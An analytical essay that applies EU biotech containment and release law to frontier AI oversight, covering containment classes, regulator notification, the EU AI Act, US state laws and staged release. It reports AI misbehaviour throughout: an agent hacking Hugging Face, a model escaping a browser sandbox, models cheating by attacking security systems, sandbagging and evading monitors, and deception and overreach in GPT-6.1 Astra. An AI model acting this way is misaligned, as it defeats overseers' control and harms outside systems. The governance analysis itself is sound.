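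Whether monitoring is compulsory depends on both the model's ability and the activity. In August, OpenAI required it for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that it had rated High. For Astra, it extended the requirement to every use with tools. The directive similarly assigns a higher containment class when the organism is more dangerous or the operation is riskier. Anthropic's original levels depended less on the activity.

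By November, the rules depended less on the model. OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, arranges safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse after release. A rule for all tool use is easier to follow than a graded one, and it does not fail when the company misjudges how dangerous a model is. It also takes more work, because the company has to monitor harmless models as closely as dangerous ones.

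Under the framework, OpenAI had promised a halt at Critical, but it halted only some training. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller runs continued under stricter controls. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused any development over safety. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether the new controls amounted to the missing Critical safeguards, which OpenAI itself judged. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the company was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

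### A worked example

Suppose that a developer is about to train a model that it expects to be very good at hacking, because its previous model already was. To put the work in a class, it needs a list of barriers for each level. No authority has written one for AI, but a simple version might look like this:

| Barrier | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Logged | Named staff only | Two people must approve | Two people must approve, and copies stay on an isolated network |
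| The model's internet access | A few approved sites | Saved copies of web pages | None | None, and no single fault can open a route |
| Monitoring of tool use | Logs | Regular spot checks | Live alerts to staff | Live alerts, and work stops unless staff clear them |

The developer begins by comparing the parts of the model with those of a modified bacterium. The starting model corresponds to the bacterium that receives the gene, and the new data and tasks correspond to the gene. The vector has no obvious counterpart. The finished model could break into hospitals or power companies through unknown flaws that have no fix yet, which is a little like a disease without a treatment. A copy that got out might also establish itself on other computers. The harm would be severe whether the model was in training or in use, so any difference in class has to come from the likelihood of harm and from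 the activity.

Class 3 seems about right for **offline training**. Without tools, the model cannot attack anything during pretraining, however good at hacking it becomes. But someone could steal the weights or connect the model to a network by mistake, so class 1 would be too low. Class 3 requires two people to approve any copying and rules out internet access, which pretraining does not need. In the first weeks, when the weights are still nearly useless, the developer could argue for class 2.

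In **staff use with tools**, hundreds of employees run thousands of copies of the model, which read the company's code, execute commands and hold passwords. The model can now reach far more, and it is best at getting past barriers. OpenAI's framework mentions the danger that a model could bypass sandboxes or monitoring, which would undermine the company's ability to track all other risks. In later tests, Astra built an attack that broke out of a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. The developer should not rely on any single barrier for a model like this, so staff use belongs in class 4.

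The developer might object that an attack is unlikely because its model is well behaved. Some evidence suggests that behaviour can improve even as ability grows. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which models faced very hard hacking tasks and could try to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra, which is better at hacking, never did.

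I would still not lower the class on that evidence, because a model may behave differently in a test.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra underperformed in tests without being detected when researchers told it to, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when they asked it to commit sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra often did this unprompted. But if a model can distort its test results, good results are a poor reason to remove barriers.

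The example also shows a weakness in using a single number. Guarding the weights and confining a running agent are different tasks, and pretraining may need the strictest protection against theft but no monitoring of tool use. Under the directive, an operator can get around this by combining measures from two levels if the authority agrees. For AI, it would probably be simpler to give each activity two grades, one for the security of the weights and one for what the running model can access.

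### Grading a model that does not exist yet

The example assumed that the developer knew its model would be a strong hacker. A biologist can usually look up the parent microbe's risk group before the work begins, but an AI developer has to classify the training before it creates the dangerous ability.

Hacking ability can also grow quickly. In capture-the-flag contests, where players break into deliberately vulnerable systems, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. A developer that judged its November model by the August score would have badly underestimated its ability. OpenAI made a similar mistake in 2026. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated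 what it could do.

Tests of the finished model are not conclusive either. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score means the test is too easy to measure the limit of the model's ability. The score may also be inflated, because the answers could have been in the training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

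Biology has had surprises too. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that adding an immune-system gene to the mousepox virus had made it kill mice that were naturally resistant to it, and even some that had been vaccinated. No one could have predicted this from a list of natural microbes. But such surprises are rare in biology, whereas AI developers expect each new model to do things that the last one could not.

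One reply to the objection is that developers can forecast a large model's performance from smaller ones. They can train a series of small models, measure how performance improves with computing power, and extend the curve. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. In August 2026 it also tried smaller runs before its largest one, much as a biologist might grow a culture in a flask before filling a tank.

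Such forecasts predict average performance better than particular dangers, so a developer can estimate a model's loss precisely and still not know whether it will be able to break out of a browser. Abilities also depend on what happens after pretraining. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI linked the recent jump in hacking ability to models working for longer on their own, which a curve based only on size could miss. Forecasts can help a developer choose a starting class, but they are too uncertain to justify a low one.

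**Classifying upwards by default** deals with that uncertainty more directly. Since December 2025, OpenAI has planned and tested as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. It treated Astra as possibly Critical on 7 August and, after more tests, confirmed the rating on 1 September. If it had waited for confirmation, Astra would have spent more than three weeks under weaker controls. Kasirzadeh argues for more such caution at higher levels, with a wider safety margin and the burden of proof on the developer.

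This default has two problems. First, if every frontier model starts in class 4, the classes no longer separate the dangerous work from the rest, and work can be delayed considerably. In August, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs stayed on hold while OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, including safety research, which it moved first. Second, the directive's rule applies only when there is doubt, and OpenAI seems to have left the model in the Hugging Face incident unmonitored because it was wrongly confident.

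A better default would apply whether or not anyone feels unsure, so it wouldn't rely on people noticing their own overconfidence. For example, each new model could start in the same class as the developer's most capable existing model, or one class higher if it will have tools that the older model lacked. The developer could then move it to a lower class after testing. This default would still miss a sudden jump in ability.

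**Reclassification at checkpoints** can catch some of those jumps. The developer tests the weights it saves during training and changes the class if the results call for it, in line with the directive's duty of review. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI also requires Astra and similar models to pass an alignment test before internal use.

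Checkpoints work only if they are close enough together. Anthropic originally set the interval at a fourfold increase in computing power, so a model that became dangerous soon after one test could have been trained with almost three times the computing power already used before the next test. The tests are also risky, because the developer must choose the barriers for a model that has tools and does not refuse requests before knowing the result. It is therefore sensible to run the test in a higher containment class than the training that produced the checkpoint.

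With all three methods, a developer can match its barriers to a cautious estimate of the danger, though not to the danger itself. That is a weaker version of the premise, but it may be enough, because the class depends only partly on the model's abilities. It also depends on whether the model will have tools, which networks it can reach and how many copies will run, all of which the developer knows before the work starts. The developer can therefore grade offline training with some confidence even if it is unsure how capable the model will be. A mistake about the model's abilities matters much more for an agent with broad permissions, so the higher class is the safer choice there.

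Someone also has to decide when the evidence is good enough to move a model to a less strict class. Under the directive, an operator who is unsure which class applies needs the competent authority's agreement to use the weaker measures. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. All of these people work for or direct a company that loses time and money while the stricter class applies.

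## Telling a regulator before the work begins

A developer that chooses its own containment class and checks its own barriers can get both wrong without anyone outside noticing. To guard against this, the contained-use directive requires the operator to tell the competent authority about the work before it starts and, if the work is dangerous enough, to wait for permission. AI law in Europe and the United States requires much less before a company starts using a model internally, and none of it requires government consent.

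### Notification and consent under the directive

An operator starts by notifying the authority of its premises. Suppose that the insulin company opens a new laboratory. Before it brings in any modified bacteria, it must send the authority the address, a general description of the building, the kind of work it plans and the containment class. It must also name the people responsible for safety and describe their training. What it has to do after that depends on the class:

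| Class | What the operator sends | When the work may start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing more, but it keeps its risk assessments on file for the authority | Immediately |
| 2 | A notification with a summary of the risk assessment | Immediately, if the operator has already notified the premises for class 2 or above; otherwise after 45 days, unless the authority objects |
| 3 and 4 | A notification with the full risk assessment | Only after written consent, which the authority must decide on within 45 or 90 days |

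For classes 3 and 4, the 45-day limit applies if the authority has already consented to work of the same or a higher class on those premises. A laboratory that moves up from class 3 to class 4 may therefore have to wait 90 days. Class 2 work in a new laboratory can start if the authority does not reply within 45 days, but class 3 or 4 work cannot start even if the authority misses its deadline.

The notification for class 2 covers the organism, the source and function of the inserted gene, the purpose of the work, the rough volume of the cultures, the barriers and the treatment of waste. For classes 3 and 4, the operator must also explain how it will check that the containment keeps working. The authority must then check that the information is accurate and the class correct. It can ask for more information, change the class, attach conditions or allow the work only for a limited time. The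 deadlines pause while the authority waits for information it has requested and during any public consultation, which is optional for each country.

Once the work is under way, the operator must tell the authority as soon as possible about any change or new information that could significantly affect the risk. The authority can suspend or end the work if it learns of such a change or information from any source. It must also organise inspections, although the European Parliament and Council did not specify how often.

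The operator can ask the authority to keep parts of a notification confidential, but it must justify the request, and the authority decides. Some facts can never be confidential: the operator's name and address, the location, the general characteristics of the organism, the class, the containment measures and the evaluation of foreseeable harm. A neighbour of the insulin plant can therefore find out how risky the work is and what barriers the company uses, but not necessarily how the company gets so much insulin out of each tank.

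### The same steps for a frontier model

In the earlier example, a developer is about to train a model it expects to be very good at hacking. The offline training belongs in class 3, and staff use of the model with tools belongs in class 4.

The developer would first have to notify the regulator of its premises. A biologist's premises are a building, but an AI developer may rent computers in several data centres and can copy the weights from one to another within hours. It would make more sense to notify the regulator of a computing cluster together with its network connections. The notification for the training run would describe the starting model, the new data and tasks, the purpose, the barriers and the plan for testing them. It would also give the amount of computing power instead of the volume of cultures and, for staff use, the number of copies the developer plans to run.

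On a new cluster, the authority would have up to 90 days to decide on the training and, because staff use is in a higher class, up to another 90 days to decide on staff use. The developer could send the second notification during training, so that much of the second wait overlapped with the training, but its risk assessment would then describe an unfinished model. The authority could consent on condition that tests at the end of training confirm the assessment.

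These waits are long for the AI industry. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A 90-day wait is about twice that long.

Location is a bigger obstacle for Europe. Under the directive, each authority oversees premises in its own country, and the leading American developers do most of their training in the United States. A European AI law modeled on the directive would miss most of that work unless it also covered models that companies later bring to Europe, and by then it would be too late to notify a regulator before the training.

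### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

The EU AI Act applies when a company places an AI model or system on the market or puts an AI system into service. **Placing on the market** means making a model or system available on the EU market for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. **Putting into service** means supplying a system for its first use, either to a customer or for the company's "own use in the Union". A system is a model combined with other components, such as an interface and tools.

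The dispute over internal use arises because the Act's article on scope mentions putting systems into service, but not putting models into service. A developer could therefore argue that its duties for a general-purpose model begin only when it places the model on the market. It could add that the Act's definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

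Pistillo finds this argument unpersuasive. Suppose a developer gives its new model access to the company's code and lets staff in its Dublin office use it as a coding agent. The model is now part of a system that the company has put into service for its own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, the model should then count as placed on the market. Pistillo also points out that the European Commission's guidelines list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because it never leaves the company.

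But Recital 97 also contains an exception, under which the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights are not affected. An agent that writes much of the code for a company's products would probably not qualify. A model that only helps with early research on its successor might, since there is no product yet. The case for coverage is also weaker if all the staff who use the model are in California, although Pistillo argues that the Act could still apply if colleagues in Europe use its output.

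The Article 2(8) exemption for early research and testing has a limit similar to the boundary of contained use. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A developer could therefore lose the exemption by deliberately testing an agent on the live internet, but would probably keep it if the agent broke out of a closed sandbox, because the developer never meant to test the agent outside.

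In the first enforcement cases under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In one incident, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face from a testing environment. The Office had found the documents that the companies supplied voluntarily insufficient. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The contained-use directive would leave less room for this dispute, because its duties cover testing as well as use.

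### What the Act requires before and after internal use begins

The Act contains one duty that can apply before a model is finished. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. EUbusiness explains that the developer must notify the AI Office of such a model without delay, and the Act sets a limit of two weeks from when the model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will. Developers plan their computing power in advance, so they can usually tell before training ends that a model will meet the threshold.

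The authority learns from this notification that a powerful model exists or soon will. Notification under Article 6 of the contained-use directive cannot provide this information once the premises are in use. But the developer does not have to describe its barriers or wait for a reply, and it could argue that it has nothing to notify while the model is only a research prototype.

Most of the AI Office's powers apply after the work has begun. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act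 News* (2026) confirms that the powers over general-purpose models took effect on time. The Office can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the market. It has no express power to suspend a training run, whereas an authority under the contained-use directive could suspend work with a culture of bacteria.

Many developers comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The code requires them to assess a covered model's risks throughout its life, including during development. But as Kwon and Casper note, a detailed report on the model is due only when the developer places it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the AI Office mainly receives a general description of the developer's safety procedures.

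OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company interprets these duties. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally "and in some cases internally"; the risk from internal deployment is that a model circumvents oversight. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. A model that close to release is quite likely already in internal use, so the AI Office may know very little about it at the time when that information is most important.

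### American state laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use more explicitly than the EU AI Act. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a report on a model only when it releases the model. But Kwon and Casper list several duties that also cover internal use. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and send the state confidential summaries of those assessments every quarter.

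Neither law defines "extensively", so a developer could let ten researchers try a model, then a hundred, then connect it to the training systems, with no clear point at which the duty begins. The review also stays inside the company, so the state may first learn of the use months later, and then only from a summary without the underlying test results.

New York goes further by requiring developers to register. Under the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years. This is the closest American equivalent to the directive's notification of premises. It gives the state a list of companies it can question, but does not include which models a company runs internally or how capable they are.

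Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An independent auditor can test claims that a summary leaves out, but an annual audit may come long after a developer has started using a model internally.

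The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they have a common standard. These commitments could bring outsiders into the companies much sooner than the Illinois law would, but they do not require the auditors' approval before work on a model goes ahead.

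| Rules | Before internal use | During or after internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Contained-use directive | Notice of premises, then records, notice or consent, depending on the class | Inspections and notice of significant changes |
| EU AI Act | Notice of models with systemic risk, if the Act applies to them | Documents and evaluations when the AI Office requests them |
| California SB 53 | Internal review only | Quarterly summaries to the state |
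| New York RAISE Act | Registration of the company | Quarterly summaries to the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | No government consent | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | No government consent | Outside auditors, by voluntary agreement |

A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and weights. But it would ban non-compliant deployment only for models that leave the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could break the law with an internal model for years before anyone noticed.

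### Select agents as a model for licensing

American law already requires government permission for some research that never leads to a product. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) regulates the possession, use and transfer of dangerous biological agents and toxins, including those that cause anthrax and smallpox. A laboratory must register before working with any of them.

*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) studies the programme as a precedent for licensing AI development. Before approving a registration, the government inspects the laboratory and the FBI checks the backgrounds of the people involved. The laboratory must have plans for safety, security and emergencies. It needs approval to work with an additional agent, and must renew its registration every three years. Inspectors can arrive unannounced. Some experiments, such as making an agent more resistant to drugs,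 need separate approval even in a registered laboratory.

By 2016, the programme had suspended or revoked the registrations of about ten laboratories, at a time when about 300 were registered. By late 2021, it had also stopped about ten experiments in the specially restricted category. An outside authority can therefore find serious violations and act on them before an accident, but these figures do not measure how many accidents the programme prevented. The favourable judgement of the programme comes partly from three former officials who had worked on it.

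The programme's main weakness is that its fixed list covers only pathogens already known to be dangerous, and a biologist might engineer a worse one. A list of dangerous AI models would have the same problem with every new training run. Anderson-Samways and Acharya prefer Canada's system, which keeps a list but also requires a licence and a risk assessment for work with new engineered pathogens. But they warn that risk assessments for AI may be so unreliable that governments also need to slow or pause development until better methods exist.

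The government could not simply apply the existing programme to AI, because the statute behind it, *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, provides for a list of biological agents and toxins. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock (2024) places this statute among the less promising existing powers for overseeing AI, behind others such as export controls and the Defense Production Act. A new licensing law might also be challenged in court, for example on free-speech grounds. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) concludes that effective regulation is possible despite these risks if lawmakers draft and apply it carefully.

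### New chemicals and pesticides

In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) searched all US federal agencies for useful comparisons and identified the Environmental Protection Agency as one. The agency controls new chemicals and pesticides before they reach the market, but in different ways.

A company that wants to manufacture a new chemical must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days in advance. As PolicyRisk's *EPA Says New Chems Are Safe* explains, the company may start sooner if the EPA finds that the chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk. Since a 2016 reform, the company has had to wait for a finding even if the 90 days have passed, so the notice now works much like a request for consent. But the rule exempts small quantities made only for research. An AI law with the same exemption might miss the training and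 testing that contained use is supposed to cover.

Pesticide law covers more of the testing stage. PolicyRisk lists permits for trials of new pesticides, as well as rules on registering factories, inspecting facilities and protecting trade secrets. These trials usually take place outdoors, so the nearest AI equivalent is a test of an agent on the live internet, which belongs under the rules for release. The select agent programme is a better precedent for a model that stays in a sandbox, because the programme regulates dangerous work inside the laboratory whether or not anyone plans to sell the result.

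### Models that change every day

Kwon and Casper describe a system that a developer assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March, its abilities may have changed a great deal, even though each change looked minor. The authority's consent to the January version, if it had given it, would then apply to a model that no longer existed.

The directive partly solves this problem because the authority consents to an activity, and the operator has to report only changes that could significantly affect the risk. The insulin company doesn't need permission every time it adjusts the temperature of a tank. An AI developer could likewise get consent to run a coding agent on an isolated network, with a stated set of tools and a maximum number of copies. It could then retrain the model daily and just keep a record of the changes. It would have to notify the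 authority again if it added internet access, or if a test showed that the model was much better at hacking than expected.

However, the operator makes the first judgement about which changes are significant. Kwon and Casper criticise the European code and the American state laws for leaving the same judgement to developers. An authority could reduce this freedom by writing specific limits into its consent and making the consent expire after, say, three months. It could, for example, limit the total computing power the operator uses to run the model. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to danger, since a single copy with the wrong permissions could do more harm than a thousand without tools.

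### Trade secrets and public information

A notification could reveal how a developer trains its models, which would be valuable to competitors. The directive separates confidential facts from public ones, which would solve much of this problem. The authority could keep the training method secret and still publish the company's name, the class of the work and the expected risks.

The containment measures are harder to publish. Hackers could use a detailed description of an AI company's monitoring to avoid detection. A model could also learn about its monitors if the description ended up in its training data, whereas a bacterium cannot learn how its filter works. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) recognise this danger and suggest that developers publish only broad summaries, while giving regulators and trusted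 outside experts the details. The law should probably require AI developers to publish what kinds of barriers they use, but not the exact design.

Charnock and colleagues also say a useful disclosure would cover a model's capabilities, its uses, the safeguards around it and the company's rules for staff. For example, a developer would state how long its agents usually work without human direction, what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and whether it has tested a model's ability to fool the company's monitors. Developers could report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

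This proposal covers any model that does important work on the company's AI research or infrastructure, even if the public can use the model too. This scope is sensible because staff may give a public model permissions that no customer has. Most of the information would fit easily into a notification under the directive. The main difference is that, under the proposal, a developer could disclose all of it after the work had begun.

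### Finding the expertise and the undeclared work

A public authority needs people who can tell whether a developer's barriers are good enough. The select agent programme employs its own inspectors. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that these inspectors usually have strong technical knowledge, but that they need regular training and could use more outside advice. Governments may find it harder to recruit AI inspectors, because companies compete for the same people.

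The EU has begun to address this. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities. Hungary has gone further by proposing to place EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, according to Martino Lena. Those teams would find it much easier to notice when a company changed an agent's permissions after an inspection.

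Outside experts can find faults in a developer's barriers that the developer has missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, who works for the AI evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic agreed to this test, but an authority would need the power to run one at companies that would rather refuse.

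Access alone may not be enough, because developers also decide what counts as "safe" and when they have tested a model enough. Martino Lena argues that they should have to disclose these decisions and present them as choices. The directive would help by requiring a full copy of the risk assessment for classes 3 and 4. It also requires the stricter measures in case of doubt, which puts the burden on the developer and lets the authority insist on stronger barriers without first proving that a model is dangerous.

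Prior notice depends on the developer giving it. Inspectors can look for unregistered work, but a running model is harder to find than a laboratory, particularly if the company uses only a small part of a large data centre. Employees may be the best source of information. California protects some of them when they report serious risks, and the AI Office has opened a secure channel for reports from people who work with AI developers. These reports could help inspectors decide where to look, but they do not replace inspections.

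### Delay

Even a well-designed approval process delays work if the authority has too few staff. Perkel's *'Select agent' clearances delayed* reported that US agencies had completed only about half of the inspections when the select agent rules were about to take full effect in November 2003. Microbiologists warned that important research on defence against biological weapons could stop. Crowell & Moring's *Pesticides, Chemical Regulation, and Right to Know* describes a similar problem in the review of new chemicals, where a longstanding backlog grew again in 2022. The Environmental Protection Agency blamed a lack of money and resources.

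The directive limits delay by letting most low-risk work start without waiting for approval. A developer could train small models in class 1 on an approved cluster without asking anyone, and start most class 2 work there as soon as it had notified the authority. But cautious classification might require nearly every frontier model to start in class 4. The authority would then have to review the industry's most urgent work under its slowest procedure, and the directive would do less to limit delay.

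A developer may also need to move quickly for safety reasons, for instance to test a stronger monitor on its latest model. The authority could give advance consent for such tests within fixed limits, so the developer would not have to leave a known weakness in place for weeks. The authority could also approve a cluster before the developer had chosen the exact model to train there, and later check only what was new.

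These arrangements would shorten the wait but would still require competent reviewers. The directive does not let an operator start class 4 work without approval, even if the authority is late. This rule is reasonable for a dangerous model, but a government that adopted it would need to hire the reviewers before the first application arrived.

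## Releasing a model in steps

A company needs separate consent under the release directive to take a modified organism out of containment. It usually needs consent more than once, because the directive treats release as a series of steps, each less contained than the one before. AI developers have also started to release their most dangerous models in steps, but they choose the steps themselves.

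### From glasshouse to market

Under the directive's "step by step" principle, an operator gradually reduces containment and increases the scale of release, taking each new step only if the results so far support it. According to the preamble, release needs this care because living organisms can reproduce and cross borders, and the effects may be irreversible.

The insect-resistant maize goes from a glasshouse to a small field trial, then to larger trials, and finally to the sale of seed. Part B of the directive covers the trials, and Part C covers the sale. Before the company can sell the seed, the plant must pass field tests in the ecosystems that its use could affect.

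Before a trial, the company assesses the risks to people and the environment, including indirect and delayed ones. For example, the maize might kill harmless caterpillars straight away, and pests might become resistant to its insecticide over several years. The company sends the authority this assessment, a description of the plant and the site, a monitoring plan and an emergency plan. The authority must then consult the public, although consultation is optional for contained use.

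| | Field trial (Part B) | Sale (Part C) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The country where the trial takes place | The country of first sale, unless another country or the Commission objects |
| Time for the decision | 90 days, plus up to 30 for public consultation | About six months if nobody objects and everyone uses the full time |
| Where the consent applies | The trial sites | The whole EU |
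| How long it lasts | The length of the trial | Up to ten years, then renewable |
| Duties afterwards | Report the results to the authority | Monitor the effects and report them, with the results made public |

Most food crops now go through a separate regulation from 2003, which requires a similar environmental assessment.

An EU country normally cannot block the sale of a product that has consent. But under the **safeguard clause**, a country with new evidence of a risk can provisionally restrict or ban the product on its own territory, and the EU then has 60 days to decide what to do. Since 2015, countries have also been able to ban the growing of an approved crop for other reasons, such as land-use policy.

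Supplying an organism solely for an approved field trial does not count as placing it on the market, and neither does supplying it to another contained facility. The seed company therefore needs no marketing consent to send seed to a farmer running a trial, although the trial itself needs consent under Part B.

### The steps for a model

After staff use, a developer could give outside evaluators temporary access, then open the model to selected partners, then offer hosted access to everyone, and finally publish the weights. Under the directive's principle, the developer would need good results at each stage before moving to the next.

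Evaluators do not always need to receive the model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes bringing in four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. This is more cautious than transferring the model between contained facilities, because the model does not have to be moved.

The next step, access for selected partners, has become common for the most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing models to partners first. OpenAI set an early precedent with GPT-2, a text generator it published in four versions, each larger than the last, between February and November 2019. OpenAI could watch how people used each version before publishing the next, but it could not withdraw a version once it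 was published.

### Was Mythos Preview a transfer or a field trial?

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. It had never held such a review before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it therefore offered access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

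This looks like a transfer between contained facilities in some ways. Anthropic chose the recipients, and the public could not use the model. The partners seem to have received less than a university does when it is sent a bacterial strain. According to the unofficial guide claudefa.st, they accessed the model through Anthropic's programming interface and three cloud platforms, so they could use it without holding the weights.

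But a transfer is exempt from the release rules only if the recipient has suitable barriers too. Restricting partners to cybersecurity work doesn't limit what the model can reach. A partner that has the model search a copy of the partner's code, on test machines with no other outside connection, is in much the same position as the university. A partner that lets the model work on live systems its customers depend on is running something closer to a field trial. A regulator would have to look at each partner's set-up, and could reasonably treat the programme as a field trial unless the partners could show that they had containment.

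A field trial exposes maize to the same insects it will face once it is on sale, but the programme gave Mythos Preview to carefully chosen defenders, who behave very differently from the criminals who might use a public version. Partner access can show whether a model is useful and whether it misbehaves on its own, but it provides little evidence about misuse. Developers have to study misuse separately, for example by paying people to break the safeguards.

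Partner access can also make the surroundings safer before the next step, which a maize trial cannot do. A Part B application has to describe the environment that will receive the organism. For a hacking model, that environment is the world's software, with its undiscovered flaws. If the partners find and repair many of those flaws first, a later public release is less dangerous.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, compares the decision with OpenAI's initial refusal to publish the full GPT-2. OpenAI worried generally about what machine-written text might do, and GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, whereas Anthropic had evidence of a specific danger. Even so, Anthropic notes that its scaling policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. Another company with an equally capable model could have sold it to anyone. Part B would have required the limited step, and Anthropic would have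 needed consent even for that.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic took the next step in June 2026 by releasing a new model in two forms. Anthropic says that Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and hacking, and that Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted for a small number of trusted partners. A seed company, by contrast, cannot sell everyone the same maize and switch on the insecticide only for farmers it trusts.

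OpenAI planned something similar for Astra. It cleared the model for release on 1 September but reserved the most advanced hacking work for a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking tasks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's other filters would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

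Under the directive, a company that wants to use an approved organism for a new purpose must submit a separate notification. AI law could likewise require separate consents for the restricted version and the full one, even though they share most or all of their weights. For Fable 5, the developer would have to show that the safeguards are hard to remove or bypass. For Mythos 5, it would have to show that the partners are trustworthy and can keep their access secure.

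### GPT-6.1 Astra fails the step to release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool, in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

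The model did not move to the next stage because its results at the current one were not good enough, which is how the step-by-step principle should work. The case also shows why consent for one version should not automatically cover its successor. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. GPT-6.1 sounds like a minor update, but it behaved badly enough to stop a planned launch.

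A developer that decides not to release a model must still decide whether staff may use it. Deception is arguably a bigger problem in an internal agent with broad permissions than in a public chatbot. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants development to be safe "in the company, or when we ship it to users". Evidence of deception is new information that calls for a review of the containment class, so when a model fails the step to release, the developer should also reconsider the barriers for internal use.

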